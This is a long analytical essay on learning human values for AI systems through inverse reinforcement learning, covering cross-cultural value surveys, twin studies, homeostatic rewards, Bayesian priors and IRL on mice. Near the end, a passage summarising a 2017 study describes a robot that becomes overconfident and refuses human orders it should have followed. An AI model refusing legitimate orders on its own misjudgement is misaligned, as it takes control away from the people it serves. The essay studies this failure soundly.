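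An arbitrary pick is less damaging than he suggests. If no correct ranking of the job and home exists, a robot that picks either one doesn't contradict any ranking Ruth holds. The danger is in a series of picks, such as swapping home (4, 7) for the job (8, 3), and then the job for a home with a worse commute (4, 6). Each swap is allowable on its own, but Ruth ends up with something plainly worse than she had at the start. The robot can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

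A bigger problem is that a strict partial ordering rarely gives an answer. If each value is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, all seven of Panksepp's systems will favour the same option in one case out of 64, and all 15 of Aunger and Curtis's motives in one case out of 16,384. A robot that kept all these values separate would ask Ruth about nearly every decision.

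A designer could instead give the robot a range of weights. Perhaps a point for family is worth between half and twice as much to Ruth as a point for her career. A job nearby that scores 9 and 6 beats staying at home under every weight in the range, since she gains 5 points for her career and loses at most the equivalent of 2. The job abroad wins at one end of the range and loses at the other, so the robot leaves that decision to her. A range still assumes a rough common measure, as Spizzirri could fairly reply, but it assumes much less than a single weight does, and most people would give up a little of one thing they value for a great deal of another.

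*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also criticises single utility functions for neglecting incommensurable values, but proposes a different remedy. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than a person's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such standards can be incommensurable too. For example, an assistant that ought to be both frank and kind still has to decide what to tell Ruth about her chess. Even if it knew its role, the assistant would still need some way to learn what Ruth values in order to help her choose between the job and her family.

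Keeping rewards separate gives an IRL program more to learn, because it has to infer a score on each value and the limits of the range. The program will learn least from Ruth's hardest decisions. If she takes the job abroad, she may have given her career more weight than her family, or she may have had no preference and needed to answer by Friday.

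## Adding culture and asking whether it can be separated from biology

The pension, the chess club and the habit of drinking coffee at breakfast all existed before Ruth was born, and she learned to want them by growing up among people who had them. Culture is the last component of Sarma and Hay's decomposition, and their claims about it affect what a robot should assume about Ruth from the start.

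### Derived values, positions and customs that lapse

Sarma and Hay regard many cultural values as derived, so a designer can leave them out of the machine's starting assumptions. A machine that began with mammalian motives might arrive at some of these values by itself.

They also suspect that many clashes between cultures are over positions, like the friends' requests for Indian and Italian food in the restaurant example, and that the values behind those positions are compatible.

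Sarma and Hay also expect some cultural values to lapse when circumstances change. A family that escapes a war zone for a stable country may no longer need some of its wartime behaviour. They extend this to whole societies. If an AI system solved major problems in food or energy production, it might find that some long-standing human behaviour had become unnecessary.

The war-zone example is convincing because the family would presumably agree. But other customs outlive their original purpose. Suppose a religious community avoids a certain meat under a rule that began as a precaution against disease. Refrigerators remove the danger, but members may keep the rule because it expresses their faith and connects them with their grandparents. A machine that traced the rule to its origin and discarded it would be wrong about what these people want. A value's origin does not determine whether it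 counts. Humans share rage with rats, for example, but few people would give a man's rage more weight than his sense of justice for that reason.

De Font-Reaulx's formula adds what an outcome is worth in itself to what it is worth for its effects. It shows when a custom should lapse. Suppose Ruth's grandmother has saved stale bread since the war. Saving it was worth 4 to her, 3 because it prevented hunger and 1 in itself. When food became plentiful, the value fell to 1. It would have fallen to 0 only if she had never come to care about thrift for its own sake. The robot cannot learn from the history of rationing whether she cares about it in that way, so it would have to watch what she does with the bread now, or ask her.

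The decomposition is also hard to test. A defender can attribute anything that people value and rats do not to cognition or culture, so no discovery about human values could count against the scheme. "Cognition" and "culture" may then be only names for what the mammalian list leaves unexplained. Ruth's wish to play in her chess club's first team depends on a game that other people invented, on her ability to plan, and perhaps on a motive to compete that she shares with other mammals. She would not have the wish if any one of these were missing, and the scheme has no rule for deciding which component the wish belongs to.

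In a footnote, Sarma and Hay suggest a test that researchers could run once the technology allows it, which is to apply IRL to large collections of video and compare the rewards it infers from people, other mammals and different human cultures. A motive found in all of them would be a candidate for the mammalian core, while one found in a single society would probably be cultural. But the learner would need a model of how each species plans, and a mistake about how dogs plan would look like a difference in what dogs want. A universal human motive also isn't necessarily biological, since people in every society cook but have to learn how.

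### What people in different countries share

Surveys give a better idea of how much people's values vary. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) distinguished ten types of value by the goals behind them, and examined evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. The types are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (which includes social justice and protecting nature), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring types are compatible and opposite types tend to conflict. A robot that learned that Ruth cares a great deal about tradition could therefore expect her to care less about novelty, even before seeing her do anything that involved it.

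In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much people's priorities among these values depend on their country. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values.

| Survey | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
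| World Values Survey | representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value that a culture teaches its members to share. They conclude that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

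Even differences that psychologists consider substantial can leave most people alike. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on 22 measures of values, moral attitudes, trust and similar matters. They grouped people by country, gender, age, education, income and religion, and found that the answers of any two groups overlapped by more than 90% on average. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, by a margin that psychologists would call medium, but 80% of the two groups' answers still overlapped. Some groups overlapped much less, such as Indians and Libyans, whose answers to the same question overlapped by only 42%, although people in both countries mostly trusted science.

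*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country of origin explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variation between individuals in how important they consider each value. If country explains 12% of the variance, 88% remains among people within the same country, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) falls to √0.88, or about 94%, of its value across all countries. If country explains 2%, it falls to 99%. Knowing which country Ruth comes from would therefore reduce the typical error in a robot's starting guesses about her priorities by between 1% and 6%.

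These percentages probably understate the differences between countries. The World Values Survey used one question for each of the ten types, and a person's answer to a single question is partly chance. This noise counts as variation within countries, so it lowers the countries' measured share. If half of the variation in the answers were noise, the true share would be about twice the measured one. Broad types can also hide disputes over particular matters, such as religion and sex.

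### The same value, attached to different things

People may also agree that a value matters but disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-eastern Brazil, south-western India and south Wales to describe situations in which a given value was important, including who was involved and what they did. The study covered 23 values, and each person wrote about four. For several values, people in the three places thought of different behaviour, although answers also varied a lot within each place. In a second study, 677 people could match examples of behaviour to values even when only people in another country had come up with the example. So people recognise examples from other countries that they do not think of spontaneously. The evidence from India is weaker because many answers there were short and some were hard to interpret.

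Hanel and colleagues also describe earlier findings that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but are less in favour of equality between men and women. In most of the other countries, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. A robot that had learned what "equality" implies from people elsewhere in Europe would be wrong to take a Turkish woman's statement that equality matters to her as evidence that she favours gender equality.

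This evidence supports part of Sarma and Hay's distinction between positions and values, because people who share an abstract value can hold very different positions. It gives less support to their hope that understanding the shared value will resolve the conflict. Two people who both value equality can disagree about whether a daughter should inherit as much as a son, and no arrangement of the inheritance will suit them both the way the Thai restaurant suited the friends, because each may care about the position itself.

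### What twin studies measure

Researchers use twins to estimate how much of the variation between people is genetic. Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA and fraternal twins about half, but twins of both kinds normally grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* includes a measure of cooperativeness, which is a character trait but close to what many people would call a value. The Swedish study had 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs. The correlation between twins was 0.59 for identical pairs and 0.40 for fraternal ones. A simple calculation divides the variation into parts:

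- genes: 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38;
- environment that the twins share, such as their home: 0.59 − 0.38 = 0.21;
- everything else: 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

The published estimates are the same, although the margin of error for the genetic part runs from 0.19 to 0.57. The calculation doubles the difference between the correlations because fraternal twins differ in about half of the DNA in question. It assumes that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones. "Everything else" includes friends, accidents and, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* points out, measurement errors.

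The genetic part is called heritability, and researchers have found it in attitudes too. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, put it at 0.53 for concern about the environment. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier twin studies had shown that some of the same genetic differences affect both personality and values. The 2016 study itself used a score that adds up many small genetic influences on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's relationship with people's values followed a smooth wave around Schwartz's circle. People with higher scores tended to be more interested in the values on one side and less interested in those opposite.

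A value can be highly heritable without being one of the motives that humans share with other mammals, so these figures cannot be used to sort values into biological and cultural ones. For example, more than half of the variation in concern about the environment was genetic, yet no other mammal has this concern, and it depends on ideas about pollution and climate that people have to learn. Genes might affect it by making some people more anxious about the future or more curious about nature.

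### Why the figures do not divide a person's values

*Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* defines heritability as the extent to which differences between individuals are due to genetic differences. It describes a population and doesn't measure how much of any one person's motive comes from genes. If everyone had the same genes for hunger, people would still differ in appetite because of illness, hard work or a late breakfast. These differences would all come from the environment, so the heritability of hunger would be zero, even though nobody would feel hungry without the genes. The more nearly universal a motive is, the less a twin study can detect its genetic basis. This limitation matters for Panksepp's systems because they are supposed to be universal.

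Culture can be invisible in the same way. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, reports that shared environment usually explains a modest part of the variation among adults. Culture could still matter a lot, because the Swedish twins all lived with Swedish customs, and whatever every Swedish child learns adds nothing to the differences between Swedish families. Comparing countries would reveal the influence of Swedish customs, but not of practices that every country has, such as money and marriage. The 2% to 12% of variation that lies between countries is therefore not the cultural share of anyone's values, nor is the remaining 88% to 98% the biological share.

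Biology and culture act on each other, which is the deeper difficulty. Sarma and Hay remark that the line between animals people love and animals they eat is far from obvious, and that on a farm the same animal may be both. The motive to care for something small and dependent is very old, but custom affects whether it extends to a dog, a calf or neither. As an invented example, suppose a person's attachment to a dog equals the strength of this motive multiplied by how far local custom treats dogs as family.

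| | Strength of motive | Custom | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1: Ruth | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Town 1: her neighbour | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Town 2: Ruth | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Town 2: her neighbour | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the first town everyone has the same customs, so the whole difference in attachment between Ruth and her neighbour comes from the strength of the motive. If that strength is genetic, heritability is 1. In the second town everyone's motive is equally strong but households have different customs, so heritability is 0. Ruth has the same motive, custom and attachment in both towns. Her love for the dog can't be divided into a biological share and a cultural share, because it would be zero if either factor were zero.

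Studying young children does not separate culture from biology, because other people have already influenced children by the time they can show researchers what they value. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand had broadly the same structure of values and order of priorities as adults. Shared biology could explain this, but even the youngest of these children had already learned from stories, rules and school. I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* cites research in which children from Latino and Asian households were already more inclined to altruism than other children at 19 months.

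### Learning one group's altruism from a cooking game

A robot can learn local values without first separating them from biology. The same University of Washington research centre helped test this. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They chose these groups because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, and they expected the Latino participants to be more generous.

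Each participant played three one-minute rounds of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points per soup. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further and can call for help. The cook on the left can pass an onion across a counter, but loses time doing so. Participants thought their partner was another person, but it was a program. They played on the left in the first and last rounds and on the right in the second, when the program passed onions to half of them.

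In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave 0.14. Individuals varied much more than the groups did. The test statistic that Oliveira and colleagues report implies that group membership explained about 4% of the variation, which is within the range that surveys find for countries. Participants whose partner had helped them in the second round gave about twice as much in the third as in the first. The others hardly changed how much they gave, and in the last round the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

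To train the learner, Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it in the pot or passed it across. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion away. An IRL program then learned a separate reward function for each group from 18 numbers describing the state of the kitchen. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, a partner holding an onion was worth 0.08 in the reward function for White participants and 0.27 in the one for Latino participants. The weights differ by a factor of more than three but the behaviour differed by a factor of less than two, so the weights are a poor direct measure of how much more generous one group is.

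The learned rewards carried over to six kitchens with different layouts, and in all of them the program trained on Latino participants put a higher value on sharing, relative to cooking, than the other program did. Oliveira and colleagues then tried a task in which an agent with a good income decides at each of 100 steps whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They translated the rewards by hand, so that "the other agent has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource". The program with the larger weight on the other agent gave more often, but this result was almost guaranteed because the researchers had supplied both the translation and the weight. A real test would have Latino and White participants play the donation game too, which Oliveira and colleagues recommend but did not do.

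They have good reason to recommend it. They mention research on Maasai men in East Africa, who behaved differently in a standard game about trusting others with money when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If people's behaviour depends on how they understand the situation, a weight learned from what they do in a kitchen may not apply when they donate money.

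There are other reasons not to read the two weights as the values of two cultures:

- Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played.
- The measure depends on skill. A player who gives one onion and delivers one soup scores 1, and a player who gives one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25.
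- Nobody's pay depended on the score, so generosity cost nothing outside the game.
- A minute with a helpful partner changed how people behaved, so the first round may show how they treat a stranger and not a stable value.

A program that learns this way would also absorb a group's prejudices, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest filtering what it learns and what it does. Someone then has to decide which parts of the group's behaviour to filter out, and that decision is a normative assumption that cannot be learned from the group's behaviour.

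### Learning what each person weighs

Since most of the variation lies between individuals, a robot that gave Ruth the average weights of her group would usually be wrong about her. Other learners start from the individual. Villin and Dimitrakakis's *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* uses IRL on several interacting agents to infer both what they want for themselves and how altruistic they are. Without that distinction, a robot that saw Ruth leave the last slice of cake for her husband might conclude that she dislikes cake.

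*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, allows for more values. The designer lists the values that matter in some domain. The program learns how far each action promotes each value, which the paper calls the value's grounding, and how much weight a particular agent gives each value. The program has one reward per value instead of a single reward, and an agent chooses according to the weighted sum of these rewards. The program learns from demonstrations and from pairs of action sequences labeled to show which is better.

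The researchers tested this on simulated agents in two settings. In a firefighting scenario, the hard part is learning the grounding. In a route-choice task on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the hard part is learning the weights, because the values are correlated. If the fastest road to Ruth's office is also the cheapest, she will take it whether she gives speed a weight of 0.9 and money 0.1 or the other way round. The robot can infer which weights she uses only on a day when a toll makes the fast road more expensive than another route.

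Several of the method's assumptions are harder to defend for people than for simulated agents. Someone has to list the values beforehand, and a value missing from the list gets no weight. A weighted sum also treats every value as exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, an assumption Spizzirri would reject. The method judges actions by their consequences, so it has trouble representing someone who refuses to lie whatever happens.

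The division between groundings and weights is still useful because it matches the survey evidence. People in Turkey and in the rest of Europe give equality a similar weight but ground it differently. A learner that let only the weights vary would attribute this difference to the weights, and might wrongly conclude from a Turkish woman's views on gender that she cares little about equality. A learner used across cultures would have to let the groundings vary as well.

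### What to assume widely and what to learn locally

Even if nobody can divide Ruth's love of her dog into biological and cultural parts, a designer can still ask which assumptions about her would be safe to make about almost anyone. Sarma and Hay's decomposition helps with this by encouraging the designer to start with broad motives, expect their objects to vary, and collect local evidence about those objects. The table applies this approach to some of the motives and values discussed so far.

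| | Fairly safe to assume anywhere | To learn locally |
|---|---|---|
| Food | hungry people want to eat | which foods are acceptable, when, and with whom |
| Danger | people want to avoid injury | which risks they take willingly, and for what |
| Care | most parents want their children to be well | who else counts as family, including which animals |
| Equality | most people consider it important | between whom, and in what respects |
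| Conformity | very little | how much it matters, and to which rules |

An entry can belong in the middle column whether its cause is genetic or cultural. If people in every country have learned to expect payment for their work, a robot can assume this about Ruth as safely as it assumes that she gets hungry. The origin of a value matters when the robot has to predict what would happen in new circumstances, because a custom that people keep only for its effects may disappear within a generation, while hunger will not.

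"Locally" will often mean from Ruth herself. The surveys suggest that knowing her country helps only slightly in predicting her priorities, though it may help more in predicting what she associates with each of them. A robot new to Cardiff could reasonably guess that people there associate protecting the environment with recycling, but it would have to watch Ruth to find out whether she cares enough to recycle.

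None of the entries in the middle column should have a probability of one. A Muslim fasting for Ramadan can be hungry at noon and still not want lunch. A robot certain that hungry people want to eat would have to treat every refusal as a mistake, and would keep bringing food during the fast.

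## Writing the assumptions down as a prior and testing them

A program cannot use the statement "hungry people want to eat" until somebody turns it into rewards and probabilities. The procedure below does this with parts from the earlier sections. It is an illustration, not an established method, and nobody appears to have tried the full procedure on people.

1. List the basic motives, and write each as a term in the reward function: R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where r₁ scores how far a situation satisfies the first motive and the weight w₁ says how much that motive matters.
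2. Put a range on each weight, including whether it is positive or negative.
3. Let the weights vary between groups and between people.
4. Add a planner, with ranges for anything about it that is uncertain.
5. Keep some probability for motives that are not on the list.

The first step uses the weighted sum of rewards from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to the paper's review of earlier work, researchers have compiled lists of values by talking to the people concerned, running experiments and classifying texts.

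For the second step, a designer might believe that company matters to most people between half and twice as much as comfort does. The prior could then put 95% of its probability between those limits and spread the other 5% outside them, so that evidence could still move the weight past either limit.

The surveys of values suggest numbers for the third step. Ruth's weight on a motive is the average for everyone, plus a shift for her country and a personal shift. If the total variance is 1 and countries account for 7% of it, the typical country shift is √0.07, or about 0.26, and the typical personal shift is √0.93, or about 0.96. The 7% figure is in the middle of the range that Hanel and colleagues found.

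Weights can also change over time. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow assume that each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change. They chose this prior because an animal's thirst, hunger and tiredness change slowly compared with how quickly it makes decisions.

In the fourth step, the designer should use the same planner for every motive unless there is evidence against doing so, so that what the robot learns about how Ruth plans for food also applies to coffee. The signs of the weights and the choice of planner are normative assumptions, so the tests below can reveal some bad choices but can't prove that a choice is good.

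### How a drive becomes a reward

Hunger is one of the easiest motives to write as a formula. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that a body has to keep quantities such as temperature and glucose close to certain levels, called set points. They define the drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

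reward = drive before − drive after

The table uses the square of the distance, for a meal of 2 units.

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth 8 to a hungry person and −4 to a full one, because eating past the set point increases the drive again. A fixed reward for food could not represent this difference.

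Several earlier models valued a meal by multiplying its size by the eater's hunger, so a meal five times as large was always worth five times as much. A robot using this rule would bring a hungry Ruth ten sandwiches. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, meals of 2, 3, 4 and 6 units are worth 8, 9, 8 and 0 to someone with a deficit of 3. They propose testing for this rise and fall in experiments to distinguish the two kinds of model. Their rule also predicts caution, since at a deficit of 3 a certain meal of 2 units is worth 8, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing is worth only 4 on average.

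The general formula covers several needs at once. If hᵢ is the present level of the i-th quantity and hᵢ* is its set point, then

drive = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

When n > m > 1, an unmet need makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is still the squared deficit when only one need is unmet. A meal that cuts a hunger deficit from 3 to 1 is worth 8 to someone who isn't thirsty, but only about 3.7 to someone who also has a thirst deficit of 3. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people do not play chess on an empty stomach. A weighted sum of separate rewards leaves out this effect, so a designer might enter all the bodily needs as a single term.

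Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximizing discounted reward keeps the body as close as possible to its set points, with later deviations counting for less. Suppose someone with a deficit of 3 can eat 2 units now and 1 later, or wait and eat all 3. With a discount of 0.9, the first plan gives a total reward of 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9, and the second gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Without discounting, both give 9, and the person has no reason to eat sooner.

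Keramati and Gutkin point out that theories of learning tend to be circular, since they say that animals seek rewards and define a reward as whatever animals seek. Defining reward by the state of the body helps anyone trying to infer values avoid this problem, because physiologists can measure glucose and temperature without first deciding what an animal wants. But these measurements don't entirely replace assumptions about wanting. On one rival theory, a set point is only the level at which opposing processes in the body happen to balance, and Keramati and Gutkin accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs. Ruth's weight could therefore stay the same for ten years without her wanting to weigh that much.

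Animals also act on an estimate of what food and drink will do for them. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to work a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of the other. Only the group that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key, although water delivered to the stomach would have relieved thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate the benefit of food and drink.

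They use the same idea to explain overeating, adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If T is 6, a meal of 2 units is worth −4 + 6 = 2 to someone who is already full, which would explain why a full person keeps eating crisps. They regard the bonus as one source of irrational choices. A designer who agrees would put T in the planner, as a mistake, while one who thinks the pleasure of crisps matters in itself would put it in the reward function, but both would predict the same behaviour.

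*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has since applied the approach to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has applied it to eating over long periods. The approach does not yet cover most of the motives that Sarma and Hay care about. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only where the body has a regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and novelty to future work. They also acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their children. A designer who wants a term for care has to invent one, perhaps by treating a child's distress as if it were the parent's own deficit.

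### A father who skips lunch

Suppose a robot sees a father skip lunch to sit with his crying son while the boy's grandmother watches. The robot considers three hypotheses: the father doesn't care much about lunch, he cares about his son's distress, or he follows a norm about good parenting when someone is watching.

The table gives invented rewards under each hypothesis. The 8 for lunch is the reward for eating a meal of 2 units at a deficit of 3 units. The −5 is the reward for eating the same meal when already a quarter of a unit past the set point.

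| Hypothesis | Eating lunch | Sitting with crying son, watched | Sitting with crying son, unwatched | Sitting with calm son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in food | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Care | 8 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Norm when watched | 8 | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The norm is still worth 3 when nobody is watching, because somebody might come in. If the father can only eat or sit and is noisily rational with β = 0.275, these rewards give the following probabilities.

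| What the robot sees | Little interest | Care | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips lunch for crying son, watched | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skips lunch for crying son, unwatched | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Eats normally when son is calm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first observation is the most touching of the three, but the robot learns nothing from it because it is equally probable under every hypothesis. The second counts against the norm by a factor of four, and the third counts against a lack of interest in food by a factor of 4.5.

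Suppose the designer gives little interest a prior of 0.1, care 0.6 and the norm 0.3. After the second and third observations, the scores are 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054. Care then has a probability of 0.432/0.502, or 0.86.

### Four checks on the prior

Before the robot observes anyone, the designer can test the prior by drawing a thousand imaginary fathers from it and simulating what they do. Under the prior of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, about 170 of them skip lunch when their sons are calm. If a designer sceptical of claims about parental love had instead given care a prior of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each, about 446 would skip lunch for no reason, which is more than everyday experience of fathers would suggest.

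A simulation cannot expose a reversed planner paired with reversed rewards, because the imaginary fathers would eat exactly the same lunches.

The next table shows how the probability of care depends on the prior. Each pair is one unwatched day with a crying son and one day with a calm son, and the calculation treats the days as independent.

| Prior for little interest / care / norm | Care after 1 pair | After 2 pairs | After 5 pairs |
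|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| equal | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 0.495 / 0.01 / 0.495 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

After one pair, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so a careful designer would not let the robot act on it yet. After five, the robot favours care under all three priors. The table also quantifies Sarma and Hay's claim that a better prior reduces the number of examples needed. To pass a probability of 0.85, the robot needs one pair with the first prior, two with the equal prior and five with the last.

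**Predicting behaviour in new settings.** If the robot has understood the father, it should predict what he will do when the grandmother offers to hold the boy, which a program that had only memorised his lunches could not do. But success in some new settings does not guarantee success in all. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a fixed list of environments, but it is weaker outside that list, where part of the error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

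A program can also predict an agent's moves well while inferring the wrong reward function. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, simulated an agent that heads for one corner of a five-by-five grid and may give up and go to the opposite corner. Each barrier it meets adds 0.15 to its probability of giving up, up to a limit of 0.9, and the count restarts after a switch. Sheng and colleagues' program keeps a memory of past events, while an older program assumes that the chance of switching depends only on the present goal, which is false here. The older program predicted the agent's moves almost as well, but acting on the rewards it inferred for the agent that had given up lost more of the true reward. Sheng and colleagues could not have found this from the predictions alone, but they could measure it because they had written the true rewards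 themselves.

The designer can compare the result with what people say, for example by asking the father why he skipped lunch. His answer is more behaviour, with a probability under each hypothesis. Suppose he says he was worried about his son, which a father would say with probability 0.9 if he cares, 0.7 if he is following a norm and 0.5 if he just wasn't hungry. The probability that he cares then rises from 0.86 to 0.89. The answer adds little because a father who wants to look like a good parent would say much the same. If he admitted that he is never hungry at noon, that would be better evidence, since he has less reason to invent it.

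### When the real motive is not on the list

All four checks matter more if the list of motives is incomplete. Suppose the father sat with his son because he could not bear the noise, a motive not on the list, and builders then fit a soundproof door. On each of the next five days he is alone with the boy, who cries, and he shuts the door and eats. Each day, this has a probability of 0.2 under little interest, 0.2 under care and 0.8 under the norm. The robot had put care at 0.86, but after the five days it puts the norm at 0.99 and is almost certain, wrongly, that the father only wants approval.

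The grandmother then visits for ten days, and he still shuts the door at lunch. Each of these lunches has a probability of 0.2 under all three hypotheses, so the robot's beliefs do not change, and it remains 99% sure of a hypothesis that predicted all ten lunches wrongly.

The reserve in the fifth step is meant for this situation. The designer adds a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.05. It makes no prediction, so it gives eating and sitting a probability of 0.5 each. The reserve makes little difference when the list is right. In the original example, it would have lowered the final probability of care only from 0.86 to 0.85. During the five days alone, it hardly helps, because the norm predicts those lunches better than chance. But each lunch in front of the grandmother raises the odds of "none of these" by a factor of 2.5, and by the end of her visit the robot gives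 it a probability of 0.99. The robot still doesn't know what the father wants, but it has good reason to stop acting on its guess and ask.

Even without a reserve, the designer could have noticed a problem, because the ten lunches together had a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, under every hypothesis. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so someone has to check separately whether any of them predicts well.

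Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this sort of overconfidence in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their robot infers a person's preferences from orders that are sometimes mistaken, and it can refuse an order that seems to conflict with those preferences. With a correct model, it can serve the person better than a robot that obeys every order. If the model omits features that the person cares about, the robot becomes too sure of its inferences and refuses orders that it should have followed. Including features that the person doesn't care about has a milder effect and makes the robot more obedient. This is another reason to prefer a list of motives that is too long to one that is too short.

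The "none of these" hypothesis gives every action the same probability, so it can fit the observed behavior better than a bad account of the father, but it also fits better than a fairly good account of someone who is merely erratic. When it wins, the robot has to consider that the planner may be wrong. The robot could lower β before adding motives, though it would then risk treating a real motive as random error.

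### What IRL has recovered from mice

Nobody can list a person's true rewards and compare them with what a program infers. In animal studies, experimenters can at least create a strong motive and check whether IRL infers it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how biologists have used IRL to study leadership in pigeon flocks, the different migration routes that male and female shearwaters prefer, and rats before and after training. Another IRL study found that the worm *C. elegans* responds differently to temperature depending on whether it has eaten. All these studies assumed that one reward function governs everything an animal does, which makes it hard to describe an animal that drinks and then goes home.

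Most of the newer work uses one set of recordings, in which two groups of ten mice spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One group was thirsty and had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not thirsty and had no port.

Ashwood and colleagues describe a mouse's rewards with a few "goal maps". Each map assigns a reward to every place in the maze, and the weights on the maps change gradually. They first tested the method on simulated agents with two known maps, "home" and "water", on a five-by-five grid. From 160 recordings of 50 steps each, the method accurately recovered both maps and the changes in their weights, after they corrected for differences in scale that cannot be determined from behaviour. But a three-map version predicted the remaining 40 recordings just as well as the two-map version, so the number of motives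 could not be determined by comparing predictions.

With real mice, the method found a "water" map and a "home" map in the thirsty group, and an "explore" map in the other group. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found two goals in each group. In that study, the thirsty mice headed straight for the port at first and gradually went back to the entrance as they got enough water.

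Ke and colleagues added the mouse's history. In their model, a mouse's next goal depends on where it is as well as on its last goal, because a mouse still near the port has probably just drunk, while one far away may be getting thirsty again. Sheng and colleagues used a small neural network to learn how much history matters. They cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 pieces of 500 steps, fitted the model to four fifths of them at a time and tested it on the rest. Their program again found water, home and exploration. It scored −0.65 on the test pieces, a modest improvement on the −0.73 of Ke and colleagues' model. If these scores are average natural logarithms per step, as their size suggests, the two models typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52 and 0.48 respectively.

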